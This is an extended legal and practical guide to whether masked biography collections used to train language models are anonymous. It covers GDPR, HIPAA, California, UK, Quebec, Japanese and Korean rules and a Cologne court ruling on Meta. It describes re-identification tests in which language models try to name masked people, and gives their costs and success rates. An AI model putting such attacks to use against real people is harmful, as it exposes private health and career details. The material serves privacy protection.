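One confident, correct identification in a sample is enough to show that a corpus is not anonymous, but showing that it is anonymous is much harder. If the owner tests 500 randomly chosen biographies and the attacker identifies nobody, the true identification rate could still be as high as 0.6% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would be 600 people in a collection of 100,000.

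This calculation uses the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit at about 3 ÷ n after n tests without a success. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the owner would have to test 3,000 biographies without a success, and even then 100 people could still be identifiable. The limit applies only to the attacker used in the test, and a better attacker might identify more people.

Testing a sample also does not show which of the untested people are exposed. To find them, the owner has to run the attack on every text. Lermen and colleagues paid one to four dollars per attempt, and at that price 100,000 biographies would cost $100,000 to $400,000. At the price Li reported, less than 50 cents, they would cost under $50,000. An owner with less money could begin with people whose biographies are online and those who held a post only one person can hold at a time, such as chief conductor.

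### Four remedies and what they cost

Once the owner knows who is exposed, *dropping those people* is usually the option with the smallest loss. Removing the 200 people whom the model named correctly would cut 0.2% of the texts. The owner should probably also remove those whom the model did not name but described in distinguishing detail, because a slightly better attacker would identify them. The loss is small but uneven, because people with unusual careers are the easiest to identify and fewer of their biographies will remain in the training data.

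Removing one person can also expose another. If the collection has two conductors who retired because of illness and the owner drops one, the other becomes unique. The owner therefore has to repeat the test afterwards. It also has to search the remaining biographies for mentions of the people it dropped.

*Splitting the corpus* keeps the exposed biographies in a separate dataset that the owner handles as personal data. This dataset requires legal work, as well as separate storage and access. Some criteria for the split are easy to apply, such as whether the subject is dead or whether the original biography is online. The EDPB does not explain what separate treatment involves, but an owner who shuffles both parts into one training file has clearly stopped treating them separately. Splitting is therefore most useful when the two parts serve different purposes, for example when the owner publishes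 the anonymous part and uses the other only in-house.

*Masking more* affects every biography, including the ones that were already safe. Marr's biography shrank from 36 words to 16 before the owner could defend it as anonymous. Better targeting reduces the loss of text. Before training, the small model that Wen and Li used to find risky passages marked 8.22% of the characters in their interviews. After training on successful attacks, it marked only 2.66%, and 77% of those characters matched the choices of a larger model that had studied the attacks, up from 20%. The small model still missed nearly half of what the larger model had marked. An owner can limit the loss further by masking only the exposed biographies more heavily, instead of dropping them.

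*Restricting access* leaves the texts as they are and reduces the number of people who might recognise someone. It rules out publication, so it suits an owner who never planned to publish. The owner must maintain the restrictions for as long as the corpus exists, and must still examine what the remaining readers could do, because the EDPB does not accept access limits alone as sufficient.

### Which records to keep

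The EDPB wants controllers to keep their records of anonymisation and testing after the work is finished, but its draft contains no list of what to record. For masked biographies, a useful file would include:

- the redactor, its version and its exact instructions, because small changes in an instruction can change what it removes;
- the people and organisations considered as possible readers, with the reasons for leaving any of them out;
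- the attacking models, their settings, the dates of the tests, and whether they could search the web or find the originals;
- the number of names proposed, how many the model marked as confident, how many were right, and how often it refused;
- the biographies dropped or masked again, and the results of the repeated test.

The detailed test results are themselves dangerous, because a file that pairs each masked biography with the name an attacker found identifies the most exposed people in the corpus. The owner should store it as securely as the originals and give colleagues and recipients only the totals. Wen and Li similarly did not release their synthetic interviews or the list of true names, and they withheld the identities they had inferred from Anthropic's real interviews. They are designing a hosted service that would let other researchers use their test under controlled access.

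### Testing again as search and models improve

A corpus can become less anonymous even if its text doesn't change, so the EDPB considers it good practice to reassess anonymised data periodically. Li failed to match one of the scientists in Anthropic's interviews only because the project was apparently still under review. The match may become easy once the paper is published. Marr might likewise become easier to identify if a regional newspaper put its archive online.

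The EDPB does not say how often to repeat the test. Given how much attacking models improved between 2025 and 2026, a yearly test is probably the minimum for a corpus that other people can read. The owner should also test again when it adds biographies, gives the corpus to a new kind of recipient, or learns that somebody has published a relevant source. Retesting the same sample shows how much attackers have improved, and testing a fresh one shows whether the owner fixed only the biographies it tested before. If today's best model only just fails to identify people in the corpus, the corpus lacks the safety margin that the EDPB recommends.

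If a later test shows that somebody has become identifiable, the corpus is personal data again. The owner then needs a legal ground for keeping and using it, must inform people where the GDPR requires it, and needs an exception for any health data. Until the owner has met these requirements, the safest course is to stop using and sharing the affected part.

On liability, the EDPB refers to *Deutsche Wohnen*, in which the Court of Justice held that authorities may fine a controller only for an intentional or negligent infringement. An owner who tested regularly and reacted promptly would be in a much better position than one who never checked again.

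### Withdrawing a published corpus

Several publishers have withdrawn or changed text collections after people in them were exposed. In August 2006 AOL published about twenty million searches by more than 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. Reporters traced one number to a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. AOL had deleted the file within three days of publishing it, but others had already copied it, and the copies are still available.

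The Justice Department withdrew several thousand of the Epstein documents and other files after lawyers told a judge that faulty redaction had upended the lives of nearly 100 victims. Sisak and colleagues report that, under the revised procedure, staff take down a document when a victim flags it, check it, and try to repost a redacted version within 24 to 36 hours. Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche defended the release by putting the errors at ".001 percent of all the materials". The share of documents with errors is a poor measure of harm to people, since a single page can expose someone.

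Correcting the emails of the collapsed energy company Enron took longer. A US regulator released them in 2003 with names included, so nobody presented them as anonymous, but they became a standard corpus for text research. According to EnronData's *EDRM Enron Email Dataset*, the organisation EDRM stopped distributing two versions because they still contained personal information. *Nuix and EDRM republish Enron data set* (2013) describes the replacement, from which staff of the software company Nuix had removed more than 10,000 high-risk items.

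According to the Library of Congress, the computer scientist William Cohen distributes another version, from which some messages were removed at the request of affected employees. The library downloaded its own copy in January 2019, so that copy could still contain messages Cohen deleted later.

Even the site that hosts a dataset may keep an old version. In 2016 researchers published data on 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid, then put the file behind a password after complaints. Journalists could still open the unprotected file through the hosting site's version history, according to Sophos' *Published personal data on 70,000 OkCupid users taken down after DMCA order* (2016).

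One day after Anthropic released its interviews, Li wrote to the company and suggested that it take the dataset down, at least temporarily, and ask the participants for their consent again. By 8 January 2026 Anthropic had left the dataset up and changed only its description, to make the consent terms clearer. A spokesperson told Northeastern Global News (2026) that the company follows rigorous de-identification protocols in research where people expect anonymity. Li pointed out that the interviewer had assured some participants that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them.

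The owner of a biography collection usually cannot give Anthropic's answer in that dispute, because nobody asked Marr or Reed. Withdrawing the collection is still worthwhile because it stops new downloads and shows that the owner acted. The owner should delete all versions, old and current, and ask known recipients to destroy their copies. A register of recipients makes such requests possible, but an open download link does not provide one.

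### Duties after a leak

After a leak, an organisation's duty to notify others depends on whether it is a controller or a processor. Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a controller must report a personal data breach to the supervisory authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Under Article 34, the controller must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. A processor must inform the controller without undue delay.

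Suppose an institute received the masked biographies on a closed server and could identify nobody. If an employee accidentally posts the files online, Marr's former players can read them and may recognise her. The institute, which had treated the GDPR as irrelevant to these texts, may now have 72 hours to decide whether it is a controller and what to report. It cannot warn Marr because it does not know who she is, so it needs the owner's help. A sensible agreement would name a contact on each side and require the institute to report incidents to the owner immediately. If neither can reach the people affected without disproportionate effort, Article 34 allows a public announcement instead.

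### Older assessments

Owners do not have to repeat an assessment that followed the 2014 opinion, but the data are no longer anonymous if identification has since become realistic.

Few owners of masked biographies can rely on the exemption. An owner who kept the originals and declared the masked copies anonymous probably did not follow the opinion. An assessment from 2015 could not have covered language models that search the web. If the owner has added biographies since then, the exemption does not cover those, because nobody has assessed them.

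## The same text under American, British and other rules

An owner with partners or subjects outside the EU also has to check other laws, some of which treat Ilse Marr's masked biography quite differently. The version discussed here replaces people, places, organisations and years with labels but still mentions the epilepsy and the music school.

### Eighteen identifiers in American health law

The United States has no general federal privacy law comparable to the GDPR. Its health-privacy rule, usually called HIPAA after its parent statute, binds health insurers, most hospitals and doctors, and the companies that handle patient data for them. A concert archive is none of these, so HIPAA would not stop it from publishing Marr's diagnosis beside her full name. Suppose instead that the hospital that treated her wrote the biography for a collection of patients' stories.

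eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, the government's online text of the rule, gives the hospital a choice between deleting a list of identifiers and hiring an expert. The list has 18 items. They include names, telephone numbers, record numbers, places smaller than a state, and all parts of dates except the year. The hospital must remove these details for the patient and also for her relatives, employers and household members. If it removes no more than that, the biography becomes:

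> [removed], born in [removed] in 1961, conducted the [removed] from 1994 to 2011. She studied under Jonas Reed, left her post after treatment for epilepsy, and now teaches at the town's music school.

The list requires removing the orchestra's name because the orchestra employed her. It allows Reed's name because a teacher is not a relative, an employer or a member of the household, and it allows the years for anyone under 90. A reader could quickly find Marr by looking up which of Reed's pupils became conductors, then confirm the match with the years. The version with labels also hides Reed's name and the years, which the list does not require, but Marr's colleagues would still recognise her.

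The last item on the list, any other "unique identifying number, characteristic, or code", might cover her career. The US health department's guidance gives the example of a patient whose occupation is recorded as the current president of a named state university. Only one person led the Tarvik Chamber Orchestra from 1994 to 2011, but once the orchestra's name is removed, the hospital can argue that "conducted" describes thousands of people. Software that searches for the other 17 items would not flag her career as a possible identifier.

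The department's guidance is strict about fragments of listed items, and a summary on JD Supra notes that a dataset containing patients' initials fails. The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that someone could use the remaining information to identify the patient. The guidance defines this as clear and direct knowledge, and awareness of published re-identification studies does not amount to it. A hospital that masks 10,000 stories by machine and reads none of them may know nothing about any individual patient. If it then runs a re-identification test and the attacker names Marr, it has actual knowledge and can no longer rely on the list for her story. The rule therefore gives a cautious hospital a reason not to test, whereas under the GDPR ignorance would not help it.

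### An expert's opinion instead of the list

Alternatively, someone with suitable statistical and scientific experience can find that the risk of identification is "very small". The expert must consider what an anticipated recipient could do with the text and other reasonably available information, and must document the methods and results. The rule sets no numerical threshold. According to the Network for Public Health Law (2020), the expert decides what counts as "very small", and some experts put a time limit on their certificates because risks change.

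This test is much closer to European law than the list is. If the hospital published the masked biography, the anticipated recipients would include Marr's former players, and a careful expert should refuse to certify it. If the only recipient were a research institute on another continent, with a closed server and no web access, the expert might certify it.

Under HIPAA, the hospital may give each story a code that lets it find the patient again, and the copies still count as de-identified, provided that the hospital does not derive the code from information about her or disclose how it works. Under the GDPR, the same copies would remain personal data for the hospital.

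A hospital can also share a "limited data set", which may keep towns and full dates. The text is still protected health information, and the hospital may share it only for research, public health or health care operations. The recipient has to sign an agreement not to identify or contact the patients. Marr's birthplace could stay in such a version, but a company that wanted to train a commercial language model on the stories would have to show that the training was research.

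These provisions were last amended in 2013, and that wording was still in force in July 2026.

### California's exemption for public information

The California Consumer Privacy Act protects California residents. It covers companies that do business in the state and exceed a certain size, for example by earning more than $25 million a year, a figure the state adjusts over time. It would cover a large AI company but usually not a small concert society. Suppose that Marr lives in California and a large AI company holds her biography.

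The act excludes "deidentified" information, which LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026) defines as information that cannot reasonably be linked to a particular consumer or used to infer something about them. The company must also take reasonable measures to keep it deidentified, commit publicly not to re-identify anyone except to test its own methods, and contractually bind every recipient to the same terms.

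Marr's masked biography probably fails California's definition of deidentified text, because a colleague can link it to her. The definition does not specify whose ability counts, so the company could argue that "reasonably" does not cover links that only a few acquaintances can make. The 16-word version says only that a professional musician worked for many years, studied under someone and now teaches, so its content should pass. But if the company offers it as an open download without terms, the company breaks the contract condition, and the text is not deidentified even though nobody can recognise her. California requires contracts, while the EDPB accepts them only as a complement to technical measures.

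The company may not need to mask anything, however, because the act also excludes publicly available information. Mahoney (2026), in *Legislative Update and Authorization of Agency Positions on Pending Legislation*, a staff memo from the state's privacy regulator, lists the three kinds:

- information lawfully made available from government records;
- information that the business reasonably believes the consumer, or widely distributed media, lawfully made available to the public;
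- information from somebody to whom the consumer disclosed it, if the consumer did not restrict it to a specific audience.

A biography compiled from newspapers and the orchestra's website fits the second kind, so the company could train on it without removing Marr's name. If a newspaper reported her epilepsy, the diagnosis is exempt too, because the act treats publicly available sensitive information as neither sensitive nor personal. Under the third kind, if Marr told a fellow musician about her illness without asking for discretion, and the musician told the biographer, the company could argue that this is also exempt. The act also excludes lawfully obtained, truthful information on a matter of public concern. In the EU, all of these facts would remain personal data.

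Mahoney criticised the words "reasonable basis to believe" because a business can escape its duties by asserting a belief. In her memo, she recommended supporting SB 435, a bill that would have removed those words and deleted the third kind. Consumer and privacy groups supported the bill, and business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. The bill stalled in committee on 13 August 2026, so the three kinds remain.

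Another bill, SB 923, did pass. Under the old rule, a company only had to delete personal information that it had collected from the person concerned, which excluded nearly everything in a biography. Frankfurt Kurnit's *California Legislation* (2026) reports that SB 923 extends the right to information collected about the person from others, and that the governor vetoed a ban on selling sensitive information. SB 923 became law on 27 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB923* (2026), and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sourcepoint's *California's 2027 Privacy Bills Explained (SB 923, SB 690, and AB 2561)* (2026). CalPrivacy, the regulator that sponsored the bill, describes its scope as all non-exempt personal information in *California Legislature Advances Bill to Strengthen Deletion Rights* (2026). Marr could therefore demand the deletion of a biography based on a private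 interview with her former manager, unless the exemption for unrestricted disclosures applied, but not of one compiled from the press.

### The British motivated intruder

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's definitions when it left the EU, so its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also starts from the means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone. The ICO's anonymisation guidance, published on 28 March 2025, covers free text and data for training AI models, according to *About this guidance* (ICO, 2025). It is not a statutory code, but the ICO takes it into account when it investigates. The ICO is now reviewing parts of it because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

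The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* tells organisations to apply the legal test by assessing whether a "motivated intruder", somebody who wants to identify a person in the data, would succeed. Organisations should assume that the intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries, press archives, public records and AI chatbots, and will talk to people who may know something or advertise for them to come forward. For valuable data, they should assume more skill and possibly a willingness to commit crimes.

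The intruder's power to make enquiries matters in Marr's case. In the invented figures used earlier, 40 women conducted a professional orchestra and later taught in the same town. A web search may not reveal why each of them stopped conducting, but an intruder could telephone 40 orchestras within a few days. The language models in the re-identification experiments could search the web but not make phone calls, so withstanding their attacks is not enough to show that a corpus passes the British test.

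The ICO is more lenient about guesses. A correct guess counts as a disclosure of personal data only if the guesser has some certainty about whom the information describes. A reader who narrows the field to three women and picks Marr has made an educated guess, but one who finds the newspaper report about her epilepsy has identified her.

What acquaintances know can also make someone identifiable. In one of the ICO's examples, an employee recognises a colleague on long-term sick leave in an absence statistic. In Marr's case, the players of one orchestra would recognise their former conductor. The ICO requires a reasonable basis for such a risk, not just a hypothetical possibility, and advises assessing recorded information first because it is easier to check. It considers doctors and financial advisers unlikely intruders because their professions bind them to confidentiality, but Marr's players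 have no such duty to her.

The ICO calls for a very robust approach to anonymisation in a public release, because the publisher can almost never retract the data. It also says that masking "is not considered an anonymisation technique on its own", though it can help alongside generalisation. The masked biography is therefore personal data in a public release, but it may be anonymous in the hands of a vetted institute, as under the EU test. If the owner keeps the originals, the copies are only pseudonymised in the owner's hands. A recipient who unexpectedly identifies Marr must tell the owner and treat the text as personal data from then on.

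The ICO's advice on large collections is looser than the EDPB's. The ICO lets an owner who cannot assess every person consider the risk that at least one or a few people will be identified, then make an overall decision about the collection. The EDPB requires the risk to be insignificant for each individual, so an owner with a few exposed people in 100,000 can more easily argue under the ICO's advice that the collection is anonymous.

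In August 2026 the ICO added draft guidance on research, archiving and statistics. Its *Consultation on draft guidance about anonymisation, pseudonymisation and research* (2026) gave organisations until October to respond. Leiu's *ICO consults on draft guidance on anonymisation and pseudonymisation for research* (2026) reports that, according to the draft, the content of a text may identify somebody even after the direct identifiers are removed, and secure research environments reduce risk without making data anonymous. A&O Shearman's *ICO launches consultation on draft guidance regarding anonymisation and pseudonymisation for research* (2026) reports that the draft highlights the limits of relying only on machine learning tools to remove identifiers, as an archive would if it ran a redactor over its biographies and did nothing more.

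### Whose position counts in a British data theft

The Court of Appeal dealt with a related question on 19 February 2026. Attackers had spent nine months in 2017 and 2018 copying payment data from the tills of DSG, the parent company of the electronics retailers Currys PC World and Dixons. According to 5 Essex Chambers' *Definition of Personal Data* (2026), the theft affected more than 5.6 million cards. For most of them, the attackers got the card number and expiry date but no name. DSG argued that the numbers and dates were not personal data in the attackers' hands, so it had no duty to protect them from the attackers.

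The Upper Tribunal agreed with DSG, but the Court of Appeal reversed its decision. The summary in *DSG Retail Ltd v The Information Commissioner* (2026) explains that a controller must keep data secure whenever it can identify the person, whether or not the thief can. On DSG's reading, a company would have had no duty to guard against ransomware attacks, which do harm even when the attacker cannot identify anyone. The court found support in the EU's Scania and SRB judgments and sent the case back to the lower tribunal.

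The case arose under the Data Protection Act 1998, which the UK has since replaced, but the barristers at 5 Essex Chambers regard the ruling as plainly relevant to the current act. The ruling concerns security. Under it, an archive that keeps Marr's original must protect the masked copy as personal data, even if no likely thief has heard of her. It leaves open when an independent recipient may treat a text as anonymous. The court's leading judge, Lord Justice Warby, remarked that it will "often prove impossible to rule out the risk" of identification from a stolen part of a dataset, as Allnutt and Markaj (2026) report in *DSG v ICO*. The remark does not bind later courts, but it would help Marr if somebody stole the masked biographies.

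### Quebec, Japan and South Korea

Quebec set out its anonymisation procedure in a regulation, most of which took effect in May 2024. Under its private-sector privacy act, information is anonymised if it is reasonably foreseeable at all times that it irreversibly no longer allows anyone to identify the person, directly or indirectly. A qualified person must supervise the work. The organisation must remove direct identifiers, analyse the remaining risk, choose its techniques, analyse the risk again and repeat the analysis periodically. The analysis covers whether somebody can isolate a person in the dataset, connect datasets about the same person or infer personal information, which are criteria close to the EU's. The organisation must also consider publicly available information, and since January 2025 it has had to keep a register of its anonymisation work.

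The risk does not have to be zero, but Marr's masked biography would fail in a public release because people could identify her from newspapers or local memory. The act might still not apply to the owner, because it exempts journalistic, historical or genealogical material held for the legitimate information of the public. That exemption fits a concert archive that publishes biographies for readers, but it fits a company's training data much less naturally.

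Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information has two categories of processed data. *Pseudonymously processed information* can identify a person only when combined with other information. A company may use it internally for new purposes but generally may not pass it to others. *Anonymously processed information* must not allow anybody to identify the person or restore the original. A company may share it without consent if it publishes the types of information involved, and recipients may not try to identify anyone. The Act therefore still regulates this second category, whereas the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data.

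To reach the anonymous category, a company has to remove names, identification codes, any codes that link the text to the original, and unusual descriptions. The Japanese regulator's examples of unusual descriptions are an age of 116, which becomes "90 or over", and an illness with extremely few cases. Epilepsy is common, so it could stay. The guidelines measure identifiability by the abilities of ordinary people and businesses, which is a less strict test than one based on a determined journalist or a former colleague. An ordinary reader could not name Marr from the masked text. The text passes only if her career as a whole doesn't count as an unusual description, and it could well count, because she is a female conductor who left because of illness and stayed to teach in the same town.

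South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act does not cover information that can no longer identify anyone, even when combined with other information, after reasonable consideration of time, cost and technology. The act still covers pseudonymised information, but organisations may process it without consent for statistics, scientific research and the preservation of records in the public interest. Its definition of scientific research includes technology development and privately funded research, so a company developing a language model can argue that the exception applies to its work.

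In February 2024 the Korean regulator extended its pseudonymisation guidelines to unstructured data (free text, images, audio and video). The guidelines are based on the assumption that no tool finds every identifying element in such data, so an organisation should keep evidence that its tool is suitable and reliable, and also check the output. For biographies, somebody has to look for clues such as "the town's music school" after the tool has run. Marr's masked text would at best count as pseudonymised, but in Korea that could be enough for research on language models.

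### The 0.09 threshold

None of these laws sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk. The best-known figure comes from the European Medicines Agency and Health Canada, which publish the clinical trial reports that drug companies submit when they seek approval for a medicine. The companies must anonymise the reports before publication, and both agencies' guidance allows a re-identification risk of up to 0.09 per patient.

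The figure derives from a group of 11 people. If n patients share the same quasi-identifiers, such as age, sex and country, an attacker who knows those details about one of them has a 1/n chance of picking the right record:

risk = 1 ÷ n, and 1 ÷ 11 ≈ 0.09

The minimum group size of 11 is a convention from older practice in health statistics and does not come from experiments with attackers. The US Medicare programme, for example, does not release tables in which a cell describes fewer than 11 people. A report whose smallest group meets this threshold is k-anonymous with k = 11.

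The calculation works for a trial because a statistician can list the quasi-identifiers and count the patients who share them, but a biography has no such list. On the invented figures used earlier, Marr's masked text fits one woman, a risk of 1. Without the health clause it fits 40, and the risk falls to 0.025, well below the threshold. People in her town would still recognise her, because the count of 40 applies only to a reader who doesn't know her. The threshold works only if the assessor has guessed correctly what the attacker knows.

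An average risk can also conceal names that the redactor missed. Suppose that a redactor leaves the subject's name in 2% of the biographies and that each of the others fits 40 people. The average risk is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.025 ≈ 0.045, half the permitted 0.09, although 2,000 people in a collection of 100,000 appear under their own names. The threshold therefore makes sense only as a maximum for each person. Even then, if every biography sat exactly at 0.09, an attacker with the right background knowledge could expect to match about 9,000 people correctly. The attacker would not know which matches were right, and each person would still be one of about 11 candidates. But a one-in-eleven chance of exposing somebody's epilepsy is hard to defend as insignificant, which is the EU's test.

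The verdicts below assume a public release unless the table specifies otherwise.

| Test | Verdict on Marr's masked biography | Deciding detail |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA, list of identifiers (hospital only) | Arguably de-identified | Her career is not clearly on the list, and the hospital may not know that anyone could recognise her |
| HIPAA, expert finding (hospital only) | Fails; might pass for a distant institute | Former players are among the anticipated readers |
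| California, publicly available information | Outside the act, even unmasked | The facts came from newspapers and the orchestra's website |
| California, deidentified information | Probably fails | Colleagues can link it to her, and an open download binds nobody by contract |
| UK, motivated intruder | Personal data | An intruder can telephone orchestras or find the newspaper report |
| Quebec, anonymisation regulation | Not anonymised | Public sources and local memory still single her out |
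| Japan, anonymously processed information | Uncertain | Her combination of career, illness and teaching may be an unusual description |
| South Korea, pseudonymised information | Pseudonymised at best | Somebody must check the redactor's output for remaining clues |
| 0.09 threshold | Fails, with a risk of 1 | Only one woman fits; without the health clause, 40 do and it passes |

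## Training on masked text that is still personal data

The owner of a masked collection that fails the test for anonymity may still train a model on it if the training complies with the GDPR. If the owner of the 100,000 biographies keeps the originals, trains the model in-house and publishes none of the texts, the masked copies are personal data because the owner can compare them with the originals. Masking still makes several of the GDPR's conditions easier to meet.

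### The benefits of masking

The EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025), which are still a draft, set out these benefits. According to Inside Privacy, the EDPB was working on the guidelines in February 2026. In July 2026 it was still citing the consultation version.

Under the draft, the owner chooses the group that must not be able to recognise anyone in the masked text. The EDPB calls this group, together with the systems and information available to it, the pseudonymisation domain, which can be as small as one department. If the owner keeps identifying information out of the domain and the masked text inside it, only the means available within the domain count when deciding whether the text is pseudonymised. Marr's masked biography could therefore qualify as pseudonymised in the hands of a training team, even though it is not anonymous for the owner.

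To get the full benefit, the owner must ensure that the team cannot restore the masked details, link the text to other data about Marr, or use what they read to single her out elsewhere. A team with ordinary web access does not meet this condition if her original biography is online, because anyone on the team could find it by searching for a phrase that was left unmasked.

Masking also improves security. A thief who takes only the masked copies of unpublished biographies learns that some conductor had epilepsy, but usually not which one. The EDPB accepts that effective pseudonymisation can sometimes remove the need to tell people about a breach. It adds that the benefit may be negligible if the thief can easily obtain the identifying information, as with biographies published on the web.

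The third benefit is data minimisation, since a model that only has to learn how biographies are written does not need Marr's name.

### Grounds for masking and for training

Masking needs a legal ground, like any other processing. The EDPB treats pseudonymisation as a safeguard within another activity, and extends the legal ground for that activity to the masking. An owner with a valid ground for training on the biographies can therefore rely on it to mask them, but masking does not create a ground for training.

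An owner who collected the biographies for a concert archive also has to show that training is compatible with that purpose. Pseudonymisation counts in the owner's favour under Article 6(4). However, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne (OLG Köln) wrote in a 2025 judgment on AI training that Article 6(4) is not itself a permission. On that view, even compatible training needs one of the grounds in Article 6(1).

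Consent is rarely practical for large collections. A concert society could write to all 300 living musicians in its archive, but a company that has copied 100,000 biographies from the web could not contact everyone in them. According to the EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), private developers mostly rely on legitimate interests under Article 6(1)(f). The draft, which was open for comments until 30 October 2026, covers text that private organisations collect from websites, or obtain from someone who did, to train generative models. It does not cover an organisation's own data, although most of its reasoning applies equally well to an archive.

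Calling identifiable texts "anonymous" breaches the duty of transparency, whatever the legal ground for processing them. It also discourages people from using their rights, since a musician who reads that the data are anonymous would see no reason to object. An accurate notice would state that software has masked names, places, organisations and years, but that readers may still recognise some people.

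### The legitimate-interest test

The owner can rely on legitimate interests only if it has such an interest, it needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned do not override it.

The interest must be lawful, precisely stated, and real and present rather than speculative. "Developing a tool that drafts programme notes for concerts" would probably meet these conditions. The EDPB recommends that developers of a general-purpose model whose uses are still undecided state the aim of its development, including whether it is commercial or scientific.

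Necessity is harder to show. The owner must check whether an equally effective but less intrusive method exists. If the tool learns equally well from masked biographies, training on unmasked ones is unnecessary, so the owner must mask them. The 16-word version of Marr's biography is even less intrusive, but the owner can argue that a model learns much less from it.

Synthetic biographies are a more serious challenge. Marr's biography is invented, and a language model could write thousands like it. The EDPB tells developers to consider synthetic data before they collect anything. If the owner argues that the model only needs to learn the form of a biography and will learn nothing about real people, it is harder to explain why invented people would not do. The best evidence would come from training one small model on synthetic biographies and another on masked ones, then comparing the results.

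The balancing test weighs the sensitivity of the data, the context, the possible consequences and what people could reasonably expect. Marr held a public post and must expect strangers to read about her career, but it is less clear that she must expect a company to train a model on it. The EDPB considers people more likely to expect this when they have published the information themselves, but someone else wrote Marr's biography. She would have even less reason to expect it if the archive's website used technical barriers to keep out automated programs.

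Masking also helps the owner at this stage. The EDPB's *Pseudonymisation when and how to apply it* (2025), a short summary of its guidelines, states that pseudonymisation can make it easier to rely on legitimate interests. The relevant technique, described in the web-scraping draft, is to replace direct identifiers with placeholders and keep the placeholders during training.

However, the EDPB warns developers not to confuse mitigating measures with those the law already requires. If data minimisation obliges the owner to mask names, the same masking may count for little in the balancing test. The owner should therefore add measures that go beyond its obligations. The EDPB suggests letting people opt out before collection, without giving reasons, and publishing an updated list of sources. Removing duplicate texts also helps by reducing the risk that the model memorises them.

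### Meta's training data in Cologne

The Cologne judgment is a rare example of a court weighing de-identification in AI training. In April 2025 Meta announced that from 27 May it would train its models on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. It had postponed the same plan in 2024 after objections, including the Irish data-protection authority's, and had since added a right to object and measures to de-identify the data. The consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW sought an injunction, which the court refused on 23 May.

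The court accepted legitimate interests as the legal ground. On necessity, facultas (2025) reports that the court thought such volumes of data could not all be reliably anonymised. On the balance of interests, Loschelder (2025), a German law firm, quotes the court as saying that Meta's measures softened the intrusion and that the data included no names or e-mail addresses of individual users. The court thus gave weight to de-identification that fell far short of anonymity.

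De-identification also helped Meta under the Digital Markets Act, which forbids the largest platforms from combining a user's personal data from different services without consent. The court held that putting partly de-identified, broken-up data from Facebook and Instagram into one training set was not combining in this sense, because Meta did not link data from the same person. An owner who gave Marr the same numbered label in every biography would create that kind of link.

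The ruling has limited value for a biography collection. The court made only the summary examination usual in urgent proceedings, and its decision does not bind courts elsewhere. The facts also differ:

| | Meta's posts | Masked biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Mostly the users themselves | Biographers |
| Details removed | Names, e-mail addresses and similar identifiers | Names, places, organisations and years |
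| Notice | Announcements to existing users | Often only a page on the owner's website |
| Way out | An objection before training began | An objection, if the person learns of the training |

The owner has removed more identifying details than Meta did, but Meta's users had an account, a warning and about six weeks to object, and Marr may have none of these.

### Illness and other sensitive facts

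Legitimate interests are not enough for the words about epilepsy, because Article 9 also requires one of its own exceptions. Explicit consent is the clearest. Another exception covers information that the person has manifestly made public, which could apply if Marr had discussed her epilepsy in a published interview, but not if somebody else had told a newspaper about it.

heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that the court applied this second exception to users who post about themselves on a public profile. For sensitive facts about third parties, the judges assumed that the ban takes effect only when the person concerned asks for removal. By that reasoning, Marr's epilepsy could stay in the training data until she complained. The judges were not entirely sure of this point, and Loschelder criticised how they dealt with Article 9.

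The idea comes from *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment of the Court of Justice on search engines. The court held that the ban on processing sensitive data applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator has to check a search result when somebody asks it to. The EDPB accepts that this reasoning may help AI developers, but only if they can show all of the following:

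- their processing resembles that of a search engine in relevant ways;
- they process sensitive data only incidentally and residually, never on purpose;
- it is difficult or impossible to tell whether, and how much, sensitive data the collection contains;
- they take measures to prevent such data from spreading.

A company that copies millions of pages from the web may meet these conditions. A concert archive is much less like a search engine, and reading a few dozen biographies is enough to learn that they mention illnesses, marriages and political views.

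The EDPB also expects developers to filter out sensitive data before collecting them and to delete anything the filter misses as soon as they find it, without waiting for complaints. Suppose that 5,000 of the 100,000 biographies mention an illness, and a filter catches 97% of them. The remaining 150 are plausibly residual. Without a filter, all 5,000 would remain, and they could not be called incidental. A simple list of diagnoses would catch "epilepsy".

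Vaguer wording does not solve the problem. The earlier version in which Marr "left her post after medical treatment" still reveals that she received care, which is enough under the definition of health data. The owner should delete the whole clause before training:

> [PERSON 1], born in a small town in the early 1960s, conducted a chamber orchestra for over fifteen years. She studied under [PERSON 2] and now teaches music.

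This version has 26 words, ten more than the one the owner could defend as anonymous. It keeps the mention of conducting, the length of the career and the pronoun, details the model would otherwise not be trained on. To use it, the owner has to accept the GDPR's duties towards Marr and Reed.

### Informing people the owner cannot reach

Article 14 requires the owner to inform people when it obtained their data from someone else, normally within a month. It must also inform them before using the data for a new purpose. The exception for cases where informing people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort is mainly for archiving in the public interest, research and statistics, and the EDPB warns other controllers not to rely on it routinely.

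To use the exception, the owner weighs the effort of informing people against the effect on them of not being informed. It does this for the dataset as a whole, taking into account the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards. In one EDPB example, a developer collects up to twenty years of posts by thousands or millions of people, without direct identifiers, and may publish a general notice instead of contacting each person. In another, a developer uses two years of discussions by 5,000 people whose names and e-mail addresses it holds, and has to contact each of them.

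Biographies fall between the two because they name their subjects but seldom contain an address. If finding an address takes ten minutes, finding them for 300 musicians would take 50 hours. For 100,000 people it would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. The concert society should therefore write to its musicians, but the company has a reasonable case for giving a general notice instead.

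The owner would have a poor argument if it masked the biographies and then claimed that the names were gone. Under *EDPS v SRB*, the owner's position when it collected the data is decisive, and it knew the names then.

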